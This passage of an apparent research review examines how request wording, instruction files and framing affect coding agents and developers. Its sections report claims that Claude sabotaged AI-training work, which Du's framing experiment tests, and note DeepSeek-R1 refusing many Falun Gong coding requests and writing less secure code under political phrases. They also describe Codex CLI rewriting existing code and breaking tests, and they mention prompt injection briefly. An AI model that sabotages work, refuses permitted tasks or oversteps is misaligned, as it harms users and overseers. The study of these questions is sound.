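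The study also provides little evidence about how sensitive people are to wording, because everyone with the same task read the same description. It can't show whether human developers cope better with a vague request than a model does, because nobody wrote a program without ChatGPT. That comparison would require another group to write the code by hand from the same description.

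## Coding agents given formal reports and casual requests

In most of the experiments so far, the model had little information besides the request. A coding agent can also read and run the project's existing code, so a brief or careless request might harm its work less. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the style of a request separately from the information in it. Casual wording made little measurable difference to the agents' success. Omitting the program's expected behavior lowered the share of bugs they fixed by 8 percentage points.

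### What real requests leave out

The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded with Claude Code and other coding agents. Kim and colleagues took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. More than half of these contained text that the user hadn't written, such as plans generated by Claude Code. The researchers removed those, along with a few requests that didn't state the task, which left 718.

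The researchers compared these requests with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger projects. GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each text into categories and classified its style. The table shows how often the main categories appeared.

| Content | Real requests | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bug reports) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem (bug reports) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
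| Environment, such as the Python version (bug reports) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

About 88% of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. Most of the real requests (87%) were written casually, while 94% of the benchmark issues were written formally.

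The comparison makes users look terser than they are, because it includes only their first message. Someone who explains the desired behavior two messages later counts the same as someone who never does.

### Building 381 tasks in several versions

The researchers needed issues that contained every kind of information so that they could remove one kind at a time. They found 302, and added 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment information, which they copied from the benchmark's setup. GPT-5.4 sorted the lines of each issue into categories without changing them. It then rewrote each part in the style of the real requests, with casual words and direct commands, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

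Two people checked samples from each stage, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked every task against the same criteria. The researchers dropped 22 tasks whose text had been badly sorted, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The human annotators judged that 99 of 100 sampled rewrites kept all the information, a better result than in ReCode.

The annotators also compared the requests before and after rewriting. They found the rewritten version more casual in 82% of comparisons and closer to a command in 97%. The rewriting was also supposed to make requests sound more confident and avoid the first person, but those changes were less noticeable. The experiment therefore mainly tests formality and sentence type. It didn't add typing errors.

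### Seven models with realistic requests

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues cut each task down to its problem statement, but kept additional details in about a quarter of cases to match the real requests. Seven models then attempted the original and realistic versions three times each, all using the same simple agent software with a limit of 100 steps.

All seven models did worse with the realistic requests. Their average resolution rate fell by 6.4 points, from 46.8% to 40.4%. Losses ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points). Repeated runs of the same model on the same requests typically differed by only a point or two, so sampling noise can't explain a loss of this size in every model.

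The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point. The shift between these two models was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers had singled out this pair from 21 possible pairs, and one such result among that many could easily arise by chance.

### One bug report, from full account to bare complaint

The 6.4-point loss combines the effects of style and missing information. To separate them, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models (two from DeepSeek and two from MiMo) on a series of versions, each with less information than the one before.

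In one of the bug reports, Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, stopped with an error because two glossary entries differed only in capitalization. In the table below, the bare complaint is RealSWE's wording, and I made up the other details to show what each step removes. The percentages are the real averages for the four models across all 192 bug fixes. Every version would also include the error message.

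| Version | Request | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal report | "Sphinx reports a duplicate term when two glossary entries differ only in capitalization. MySQL and mysql should be separate terms. The error occurs on building a glossary that contains both. The environment is Python 3.8 on Linux. The problem first appeared today." | 56.2% |
| Casual, same information | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing. Make MySQL and mysql separate terms. Build a glossary with both to see it. Python 3.8, Linux. Started today." | 56.2% |
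| Additional details removed | As above, without "Started today" | 54.5% |
| Environment removed | As above, without "Python 3.8, Linux" | 55.2% |
| Steps to reproduce removed | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing. Make MySQL and mysql separate terms." | 54.4% |
| Bare complaint | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." | 46.4% |

Rewording the bug reports while keeping all their information changed the average by 0.0 points. Removing the additional details, environment and steps to reproduce lowered it by 1.8 points in total, and no single removal caused a significant drop. Removing the desired behavior then lowered it by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for all four models. The drop didn't depend much on the order of removal. When the researchers removed the desired behavior from other combinations of details, the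 two DeepSeek models lost between 6 and 10 points.

Given only the complaint about Sphinx, the agent could let the glossary hold both terms, or it could merge the two entries and hide the error. Either change would stop the complaint, but only the first would give the user separate terms.

The tests may account for part of the 8-point loss. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements describing the behavior that the hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the issue before sorting it, and much of the list probably ended up under "desired behavior". An agent without that text could fix a bug sensibly and still fail the tests.

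The results for feature requests are less clear. Rewording the requests without removing information lowered the average resolution rate by 1.8 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −3.9 to +0.7. Removing the motivation lowered the average rate by another 3.4 points, but the drop was significant for only one model. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less because a feature request already describes the desired behavior.

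The four models scored about 4.6 points lower on average with the barest versions of the feature requests than with the originals. Taken at face value, the change in style accounts for more than a third of that drop. The evidence that style hardly matters is therefore stronger for bug fixes than for new features.

### Could style still matter?

None of the eight style comparisons (four models, each with two types of task) was statistically significant. Chance could plausibly have produced the differences, though style may still have an effect.

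The significance test counts only the tasks whose result changes between the two versions. Suppose rewording changes the result for 16 of the 192 bug fixes. If style had no effect, about half of these changes would be gains and half losses. Because the researchers made eight comparisons, they applied a stricter standard to each one to avoid false alarms. To meet it, at least 14 of the 16 changes would have to go in the same direction, a net change of 12 tasks, or about 6 percentage points. A real loss of 3 percentage points would usually go undetected.

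The confidence intervals show what the experiment can rule out. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimated effect of style on bug fixes was −1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +1.1. An effect as large as the loss from removing the desired behavior is therefore unlikely. On feature requests, the same model's interval ran from −8.8 to +3.6, which leaves room for a substantial loss. (These estimates count a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded, so they differ slightly from the averages above.)

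To show that style makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, say those under 2 points, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that range. The intervals in this experiment are too wide for that.

The smallest of the eight p-values was about 0.04 before correction for multiple comparisons. Eight comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an effect, though worth a larger test. As in the earlier experiments, results on individual tasks can also change even when the average change is near zero.

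### When style and content change together

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2026), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, also rewrote benchmark issues as requests like those developers send to coding assistants, and found larger losses. But as Kim and colleagues point out, their rewriting changed several properties of each request at once. The losses could come from the casual wording, the missing details or both, so the result isn't evidence that agents are sensitive to style.

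The main RealSWE comparison also changes style and content together, so this alone can't explain why its losses were smaller. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and may have removed different amounts of information. RealSWE's realistic requests still averaged 1,417 characters, partly because they kept error messages and other technical text. For SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents also received any function signatures that came with the original task. Rewrites that removed these clues would probably cause larger losses.

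### What an agent can find in the repository

An agent can find some missing details itself. It can check the Python version with a single command and often reproduce an error with a short script. That may explain why removing the environment details and the steps to reproduce did so little damage. The desired behavior is harder to recover, because the existing code shows what the program does now, which is wrong if there is a bug. Tests, documentation and similar functions elsewhere in the project may still offer clues.

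The agents in RealSWE didn't investigate much more when given the realistic requests, which contained less information. They took only 1.8% more steps on average.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary information agents had worked out before they wrote code. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make a change, 64.5% about how to make it, and 41.6% about constraints and how to check the result. Codex and OpenCode scored lower but showed the same pattern. A repository therefore seems to help agents most with finding the right place to edit.

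Sometimes an agent fills a gap in a request from its training. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a task about how a program should interpret two-digit years. The request left out the details, but Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards, assumed that the program's fixed cutoff was the problem and wrote a correct fix. The model may have used general knowledge or remembered the original issue, since SWE-bench tasks are public.

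A wrong guess can do more harm outside a test environment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents unclear instructions, based on real incidents, for managing computer systems. When the instructions didn't specify which system to change, agents often changed the wrong one. Hints that a mistake would have wide consequences had little effect on their behavior.

### How often agents ask

An agent that can't find a detail can ask the user for it. To measure how often agents do this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the details needed to solve them. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, along with an instruction that it could ask questions. A neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one told it that success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows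 how often each model asked a question.

| Model | Summary, neutral | Full issue, neutral | Summary, strong | Full issue, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

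A good agent would ask questions often when it has only the summary and rarely when it has the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to this. Llama asked about equally often in both cases, so its questions didn't show that it had detected missing information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even with the strong instruction. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

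The wording of the instruction also had large and inconsistent effects. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made the Claude models ask more often about the summaries, but cut DeepSeek-V2's rate from 69% to 6%. These figures include only questions in an agent's first three turns, so they exclude any agent that explored the code first and asked later.

*CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on newer models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that they still often fail to ask necessary questions when the model itself decides whether to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses tasks in which a gap or contradiction becomes apparent only after the agent has started work. Some agents never noticed the gap, while others recognized that they were unsure but still made mistakes. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask more selectively improved both its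 questions and its pass rate, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

### What the answers recover

In another part of *Ambig-SWE*, the agents had to ask questions before solving the summarized issues. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue. With these answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the resolution rate it had when given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, while DeepSeek-V2 and Llama reached 59% and 54%.

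Useful questions asked for something specific that the user was likely to know. In one task, where a function failed on a certain type of input, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which function it was, and the simulated user named it. In another, Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, but the user replied that it didn't have that information. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and averaged about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, which asked questions only when given an extra instruction, averaged six and often asked for details already in the code.

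In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work on a similar set of incomplete issues between two agents. One wrote the code while the other checked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the experiment, reports that an agent that couldn't ask questions solved 54.8% of the incomplete tasks, while an agent with the full issues solved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered almost all of the 15.6-point loss. This loss is more than twice the average in RealSWE, but the summaries also left out far more information than a typical casual request does.

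According to the article, the pair of agents asked questions on 68.8% of tasks. On the rest, the pair solved 76.9%, about the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. These tasks evidently didn't need a question, and adding a second agent didn't help with them. The overall figures imply that when the pair did ask, it solved 66% of tasks, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the answers, not from having two agents.

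Asking more questions is not always better. With Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged nearly nine on each, compared with about three with Claude, but also solved 69.4% overall. The simulated user had the complete issue, while real users might not know all the answers or have the patience for nine questions.

### Do human developers ask more?

Edwards and Schuster write that human developers naturally resolve unclear requests by asking questions, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues make a similar claim. Neither experiment tested this by giving people the same incomplete requests.

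*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of general conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. This is the closest figure available, but it can't be applied to developers and current agents because those people weren't writing software and the models are now old.

Records of freelance work offer indirect evidence. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations between clients and developers on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. When the first request left out requirements, an average of 69% of the missing ones came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This figure doesn't distinguish between details that developers asked for and details that clients volunteered.

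Human developers can also leave out what a request doesn't mention, as many did with security measures in experiments on password storage. It is still unclear whether people ask for clarification more often than agents when a bug report doesn't state the desired behavior. To find out, researchers would need to give both the same incomplete reports and the same opportunity to ask.

### Tests with stronger models

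RealSWE didn't include the most capable models of 2026. Kim and colleagues note that they didn't test GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger systems. A more capable agent might infer the desired behavior more often, but it can't reliably choose between two reasonable fixes if nothing in the request or the repository favors one.

*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each on 30 long projects with four kinds of simulated user. The models passed an average of 78.5% of the tests for the requested functions when the simulated users were software architects, but 23.0% on the same projects when the users couldn't code. Claude Opus 5 passed 93.6% with the architects, so it was capable of doing the tasks themselves.

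The 55-point gap is far larger than any effect in RealSWE, but it reflects more than wording. The simulated non-coders gave vaguer requests, couldn't check the code and sometimes asked for the wrong thing. Their sessions were also about half as long, so they may have ended before the user requested every function.

Claude Opus 5 asked the user questions in 55% of its turns, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but their final scores were almost the same (52.2% and 51.5%). GPT-5.6 Sol may have inferred more without asking, or Claude Opus 5 may have asked questions it didn't need to. How often an agent asks questions is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how well it handles an incomplete request.

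*SWE-Clar* tested even newer models on 100 software projects based on paid Upwork jobs. The agents had to question a simulated client before they started coding, and they couldn't ask anything afterward. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 completed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%.

Li and colleagues measured the value of the questions with two smaller models:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
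|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The numbers in the first column are so low partly because the client's initial request could leave out how to run the program and what its output should look like. An agent that guessed these details wrong would fail the tests even if the rest of its program worked. The gap between the other two columns is more informative. Even with a cooperative client and no limit on questions, both models did much worse than when they had the full requirements from the start.

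This comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models. Neither *SWE-Clar* nor *SWE-Journey* gave any model the same information in both formal and casual wording, so they can't show whether RealSWE's finding about style also holds for the strongest agents.

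## One sentence added to a coding agent's instructions

RealSWE changed the request itself, but a developer can also keep the request the same and add a sentence about something else, such as who will read the code or which rules take priority. The added sentence may help determine which program is correct, or it may change only the framing (how the task is presented). In two experiments from late 2026, a sentence that resolved a conflict between a project's code and its documentation reversed most of the agents' choices, while a sentence about the code's future use mainly made the agent work longer.

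### Code that no human will review

In late November 2026, several developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging work on other AI models. One post, which compared training results from Claude and a Gemini model, reached 1.2 million views. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Sabotage*, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, tested the narrower question of whether Claude Code works differently on the same task when only the stated use of the code changes.

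The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5. Its main task was to rewrite parts of neural networks as GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. A session succeeded only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than the original in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

In some sessions, the prompt contained only the task. In others, it also said that the code would become training data for a new model. A third version of the prompt added that no human would review the code.

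On the first eight network designs, the success rate fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 with the third version, a relative drop of 25%. Du then repeated the experiment on 36 other designs, and the drop shrank to 7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 25% worse to 11% better, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the first estimate. In this rerun, sessions that mentioned only training data had a lower success rate than those that also ruled out human review, which doesn't fit a pattern of each added line making the code worse.

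Eight designs is also a very small sample. If the agent had gone from always solving two of them to never solving either, the success rate would have fallen by 25 percentage points, more than the gap in the first experiment.

### What the 20-minute limit did

The first experiment stopped every session after 20 minutes. With the full framing, 39% of sessions reached that limit, compared with 5% for the plain task. Sessions with the full framing used 42 to 62% more resources, depending on the measure. If a session that normally takes 15 minutes ran 42% longer, it would take about 21 minutes, and the limit would stop it even if the agent was about to finish a good kernel.

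The time limit could therefore make slower work look worse. The share of sessions that ran out of time differed by 34 percentage points, more than the 23-point difference in success. Cornelißen notes that seven of the sessions that ran out of time had already saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed.

The limit may not have caused the whole gap, since an agent may run for a long time because it is stuck, and more time might not help. A longer limit is a better test. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes an updated version of the study, which covers 855 sessions and includes runs with a 60-minute limit. In those runs, about nine in ten kernels passed under each framing.

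The difference in effort remained. Sessions with the unreviewed framing ran 25% longer than plain ones and took 22% more turns (a turn is one response from the model, often followed by an action such as running a test). Du also tested a version in which a staff engineer would review every line of the training data and sign off by name. Sessions with that version were slightly shorter than plain ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

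### Is the extra work a problem?

Du suggests that the agent may spend the extra time checking its work, but leaves the cause open. Such checking would be reasonable, since the added sentence gives the agent a reason to be more careful, even though it adds no information about what the kernel should compute. A careful programmer might also run more tests after learning that nobody else would look at the code.

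A second task produced a similar result. The agent had to find and fix one planted bug in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. In the first 81 sessions, it always found the same fix, but it took an average of 5.7 turns with the full framing, compared with 4.8 with the plain task. The median time stayed at about 90 seconds. The updated version reports that the agent fixed the bug in all 162 sessions. The task was too easy to show whether the framing affected the agent's ability to find bugs.

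The extra effort counts against the version of the sabotage theory in which the model deliberately does less work, but other versions remain possible. The kernel score has a single speed threshold, so a kernel that barely beats PyTorch counts the same as one that runs ten times as fast. A framing that made the kernels slower, but not slower than PyTorch, wouldn't change the success rate.

Asking Claude wouldn't establish whether it sabotaged the work. Cornelißen cites a warning from company founder Drew Breunig that a model will almost always apologize after a long, disappointing session, even for good decisions. Zafar points out that Du's scores avoid this problem because they depend only on running the code.

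The experiment also lacks two useful controls. One is an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, a baseline like the neutral paraphrases that *Compared to What?* used. The other is a task unrelated to AI, with the same statement that no human will review the result. If the agent took longer on that task too, the cause would probably be the lack of review, not the connection with model training.

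In the first kernel experiment, the script that checked the kernels contained comments about the study's purpose, which were another possible clue. The comments were the same for every framing, but an agent that read them might have reacted differently depending on the rest of its prompt. Du also tested only Opus 5.5, so the results can't show the behavior of Claude Fable 5.2, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic deliberately limited.

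### A sentence that chooses between print and logging

Many projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex CLI. The file might tell the agent to report progress with print, a basic Python command that displays text. If the team later switches to logging, which can also record messages in a file, and nobody updates the instructions, they will still call for print while all the existing code uses logging.

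Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this. Each project had working code, tests and a request for a new feature. Writing the feature required four or five choices between the convention in the instruction file and the one in the code. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions. For example, in some projects the file specified print and the code used logging, and in others the reverse was true, so an agent's general preference for logging couldn't produce the result.

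Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, attempted every project twice without an extra sentence and twice with one. The sentence went into the user's instruction file, which applies to all their projects. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation and the code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply.

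Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The table shows the results for each agent.

| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
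| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code usually pointed out that the existing code and the instructions file disagreed, then followed the file anyway. Codex CLI sometimes changed the old code too. In one project, AGENTS.md asked for plain text constants, so the agent removed a data type called Column from the existing program, and the project's original tests could no longer load it. The original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites.

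Claude Code's programs passed all the tests with either convention, although the sentence changed most of the agent's choices. A team that measured only the pass rate would miss the large differences that its reviewers would see in the code.

### Why this sentence carries information

A feature request that doesn't mention progress messages allows either print or logging. The instruction file supports one and the existing code the other. The added sentence determines which to use, so an agent that understands it should write different code. Telling the agent that its kernel will become training data doesn't resolve a similar choice, because the kernel still has to do the same calculation and beat the same PyTorch program.

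Xu and Wu attribute the agents' original preference to how each source reaches the model. Agent software puts the instruction file in the prompt as an instruction, but the model sees the existing code only when it opens a file with a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions. This protects users from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or document to take control of an agent. The added sentence is also an instruction, so the model can follow the code without ranking tool output above its instructions.

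Claude Code introduces its instruction file with a statement that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". This wording can't be the main reason agents follow the file, because Codex CLI has no such statement and followed the file even more often.

The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Xu and Wu could have done so by placing the same sentence in an ordinary project document, which the model would read with a tool. If the explanation is right, the sentence should have less effect there. They also combined the rule about priority with a request to report inconsistencies, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But Claude Code almost always reported the conflict even without the sentence, so reporting alone isn't enough to make it follow the code.

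The agents' original behavior wasn't necessarily a mistake. Xu and Wu treat the file as the outdated source in every project, but an agent may have no way to know that. Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging and adds the new rule to CLAUDE.md before converting the old modules. The file is then correct, and the added sentence would lead the agent to keep using print. The experiment didn't include this case. The sentence is worth adding only if the existing code is normally the better guide.

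Outdated files are common enough for that to be a practical choice. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the instruction files had never changed after developers added them. Some of those files may still be correct, but files become outdated even in active projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, one of its instruction files still listed version 18 for another 13 days.

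### Short requests for better testing

Developers often add general instructions about how to work, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes". These don't change what the program must do, but they could improve it by leading the agent to find more bugs. Luu tested this in 2026 in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* by asking Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust.

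Luu compared the plain request with 25 versions that each added a short instruction. He ran all 26 prompts 80 times each at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test. Luu also tested four skills, which are longer files of guidance that an agent can consult.

Before seeing the results, Luu published several predictions with a confidence level for each.

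| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat the plain request | 95% | The plain request did well above average, and no version was far ahead of the rest |
| Test-driven development, in which tests come before the code, will do worse | 55% | It did poorly |
| Formal methods, which use mathematical proofs or models to check a program, will not do better | 52% | At high effort, they were slightly behind methods that test many generated inputs; at medium effort, the results were mixed |
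| Three published skills will not do better | 55 to 65% | They underperformed |

The predictions fit the results fairly well, but most of them gave probabilities close to 50%, so they are little evidence that anyone can predict which short instruction will help.

Differences between individual versions may also be due to chance. With 80 runs per version, a gap between two success rates may need to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. Even if no addition had any effect, two or three of the 50 comparisons with the plain request (25 additions at two effort levels) would look significant on average. The top score on this list is therefore probably due in part to luck, which matters when choosing an instruction by its score.

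Luu found a more useful explanation in what the agents did. They often wrote their usual tests inside whichever testing framework the prompt named. When the prompt asked for formal methods, they mostly proved properties that had little to do with likely bugs. When it asked for random testing, many of the inputs were invalid, so the program rejected them without running much of its code.

One weak test was for a feature that reads four streams of data. The agent used four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed up their order. Using four different streams would expose that mistake, but an instruction to use a particular testing library doesn't call for this, and the agent may not do it unprompted.

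Luu wrote the fourth skill to steer the agent away from its usual habits, and it did reasonably well. That fits the idea that specific advice is more useful than the name of a technique, but this is the result of only one skill. Luu saw similar behavior in 40 runs per version on IMAP, a standard for reading email, so the problem doesn't seem limited to compression.

### Politically sensitive phrases and insecure code

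Framing can also affect a program's security when it adds no technical requirement. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that 19% of the programs written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, were vulnerable when the prompt contained no added context. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

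The researchers paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of added phrases and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests in total, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports. Each program received a score from 1 for secure to 5 for critically vulnerable. The flaws included passwords or keys written directly into the code and unsafe handling of users' input.

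The additions included ordinary contexts, such as "for a financial institution", and phrases that are politically sensitive in China, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned there. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that DeepSeek was more likely to write insecure code when phrases were added, especially political ones. The ordinary phrases provide the kind of comparison that Du's experiment lacks.

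The figure for Tibet is weak evidence on its own. The model wrote only 250 programs for each of the 121 combinations of phrases, so chance alone could produce a few gaps of this size. The prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, so attributing the increase to the word "Tibet" would require a comparison with a similar system elsewhere. A consistent difference between political and ordinary phrases is more convincing than any single percentage.

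CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's suggestion that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have unintentionally taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work such as programming.

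DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after producing a detailed plan in its reasoning, according to The Hacker News (2025). A developer can see a refusal and switch to another model, but may not notice a missing security check. CrowdStrike stressed that the phrases raise the average risk but don't make every program insecure, so a developer who tries one once could easily see no difference.

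## Human developers told, or not told, to store passwords securely

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly asked students and freelance developers to write the registration code for a website, telling only some of them to store users' passwords securely. In the most recent experiment, 4 of the 40 freelancers who were not told to do so met the industry standard on their first attempt, compared with 19 of the 40 who were.

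### What secure storage requires

A website can check a user's password without storing it. It can store a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and compare it with the hash of what the user types at login. Someone who steals the database can still hash a long list of common passwords and look for matches. To make this harder, the program can combine each password with a salt, a random value created for each user, before hashing it. The thief then has to repeat the work for every user. The function should also be slow, to limit how quickly an attacker can test guesses. MD5 and SHA-256 are fast, while bcrypt repeats its calculation 1,024 times at a common default setting. Argon2 is stronger still because each guess also takes a lot of memory.

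The researchers score each program from 0 to 7, with points for hashing, salting, the length of the hash and salt, the number of repetitions and similar details. An unsalted MD5 hash scores 1, an unsalted SHA-256 hash scores 2, and bcrypt at its default setting scores 6. A score of 6 counts as the industry standard, and the seventh point requires a function like Argon2. Base64, which several developers used, scores 0 because it only rewrites the password in other characters, which anyone can reverse.

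### Students who stored passwords as plain text

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to finish the registration code for a university social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten only that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made tools for storing passwords, and the other half used a framework without them.

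None of the ten students who were not asked to store passwords securely protected them at all, including the five who had Spring's tools. Among the students who were asked, seven hashed the passwords and four scored 6. Three of those four used Spring's version of bcrypt. The tools therefore seemed to help only students who knew to look for them.

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the plain-text passwords. In a pilot, some students who had finished without securing the passwords went back and added protection after seeing survey questions about password storage.

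*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) expanded the experiment to 40 students. Only 2 of the 20 students who weren't asked to store passwords securely attempted to do so, compared with 14 of the 20 who were asked. This wasn't an independent replication, because 18 of the students came from the 2017 study. The instructions also differed by more than one sentence, since the students who were asked knew the study's true purpose, which may have made them take security more seriously.

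### Freelancers who thought the job was real

Many of the students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer and hiring 43 freelancers to finish a site for sharing sports photos. They offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, but eventually paid everyone €200. They excluded one freelancer, who suspected that the job was a study, from the statistical comparison.

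Of the 21 freelancers who were not asked to store passwords securely, 4 hashed them in their first submission, compared with 13 of the 21 who were asked. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), but its size was very uncertain. The estimated odds ratio was 6.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 37.

This comparison counts any hash as secure, even unsalted MD5, which five of the 13 used. If only scores of 6 count, 2 of 21 freelancers qualify without the request and 5 of 21 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The request clearly led more freelancers to try to protect the passwords, but there is weaker evidence that it led more of them to succeed.

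Some of the difference may also come from who took the job. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the version that mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 for the version that didn't. Developers who knew little about security may have turned down the version that mentioned it more often, which would make asking for security look more effective than it was.

When a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the researchers asked, "Could you also store it securely?" Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 hashed the passwords, three used Base64 and three used encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse. One called the change "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 within ten minutes, while another asked for an extra €20.

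In 2020, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replication*, but told the freelancers that it was a study. Of the submissions, 15 of 22 were secure when freelancers were asked to store passwords securely, compared with 5 of 21 when they weren't. These results are close to those of 2019, so the earlier freelancers' belief that they were working for a real company probably made little difference.

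### Eighty freelancers in the age of AI assistants

Those experiments took place before ChatGPT and similar assistants existed. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers recruited on Upwork between February and June 2024. The participants knew they were taking part in research. They averaged almost seven years of experience with Java, and most already knew the database and frameworks for the task.

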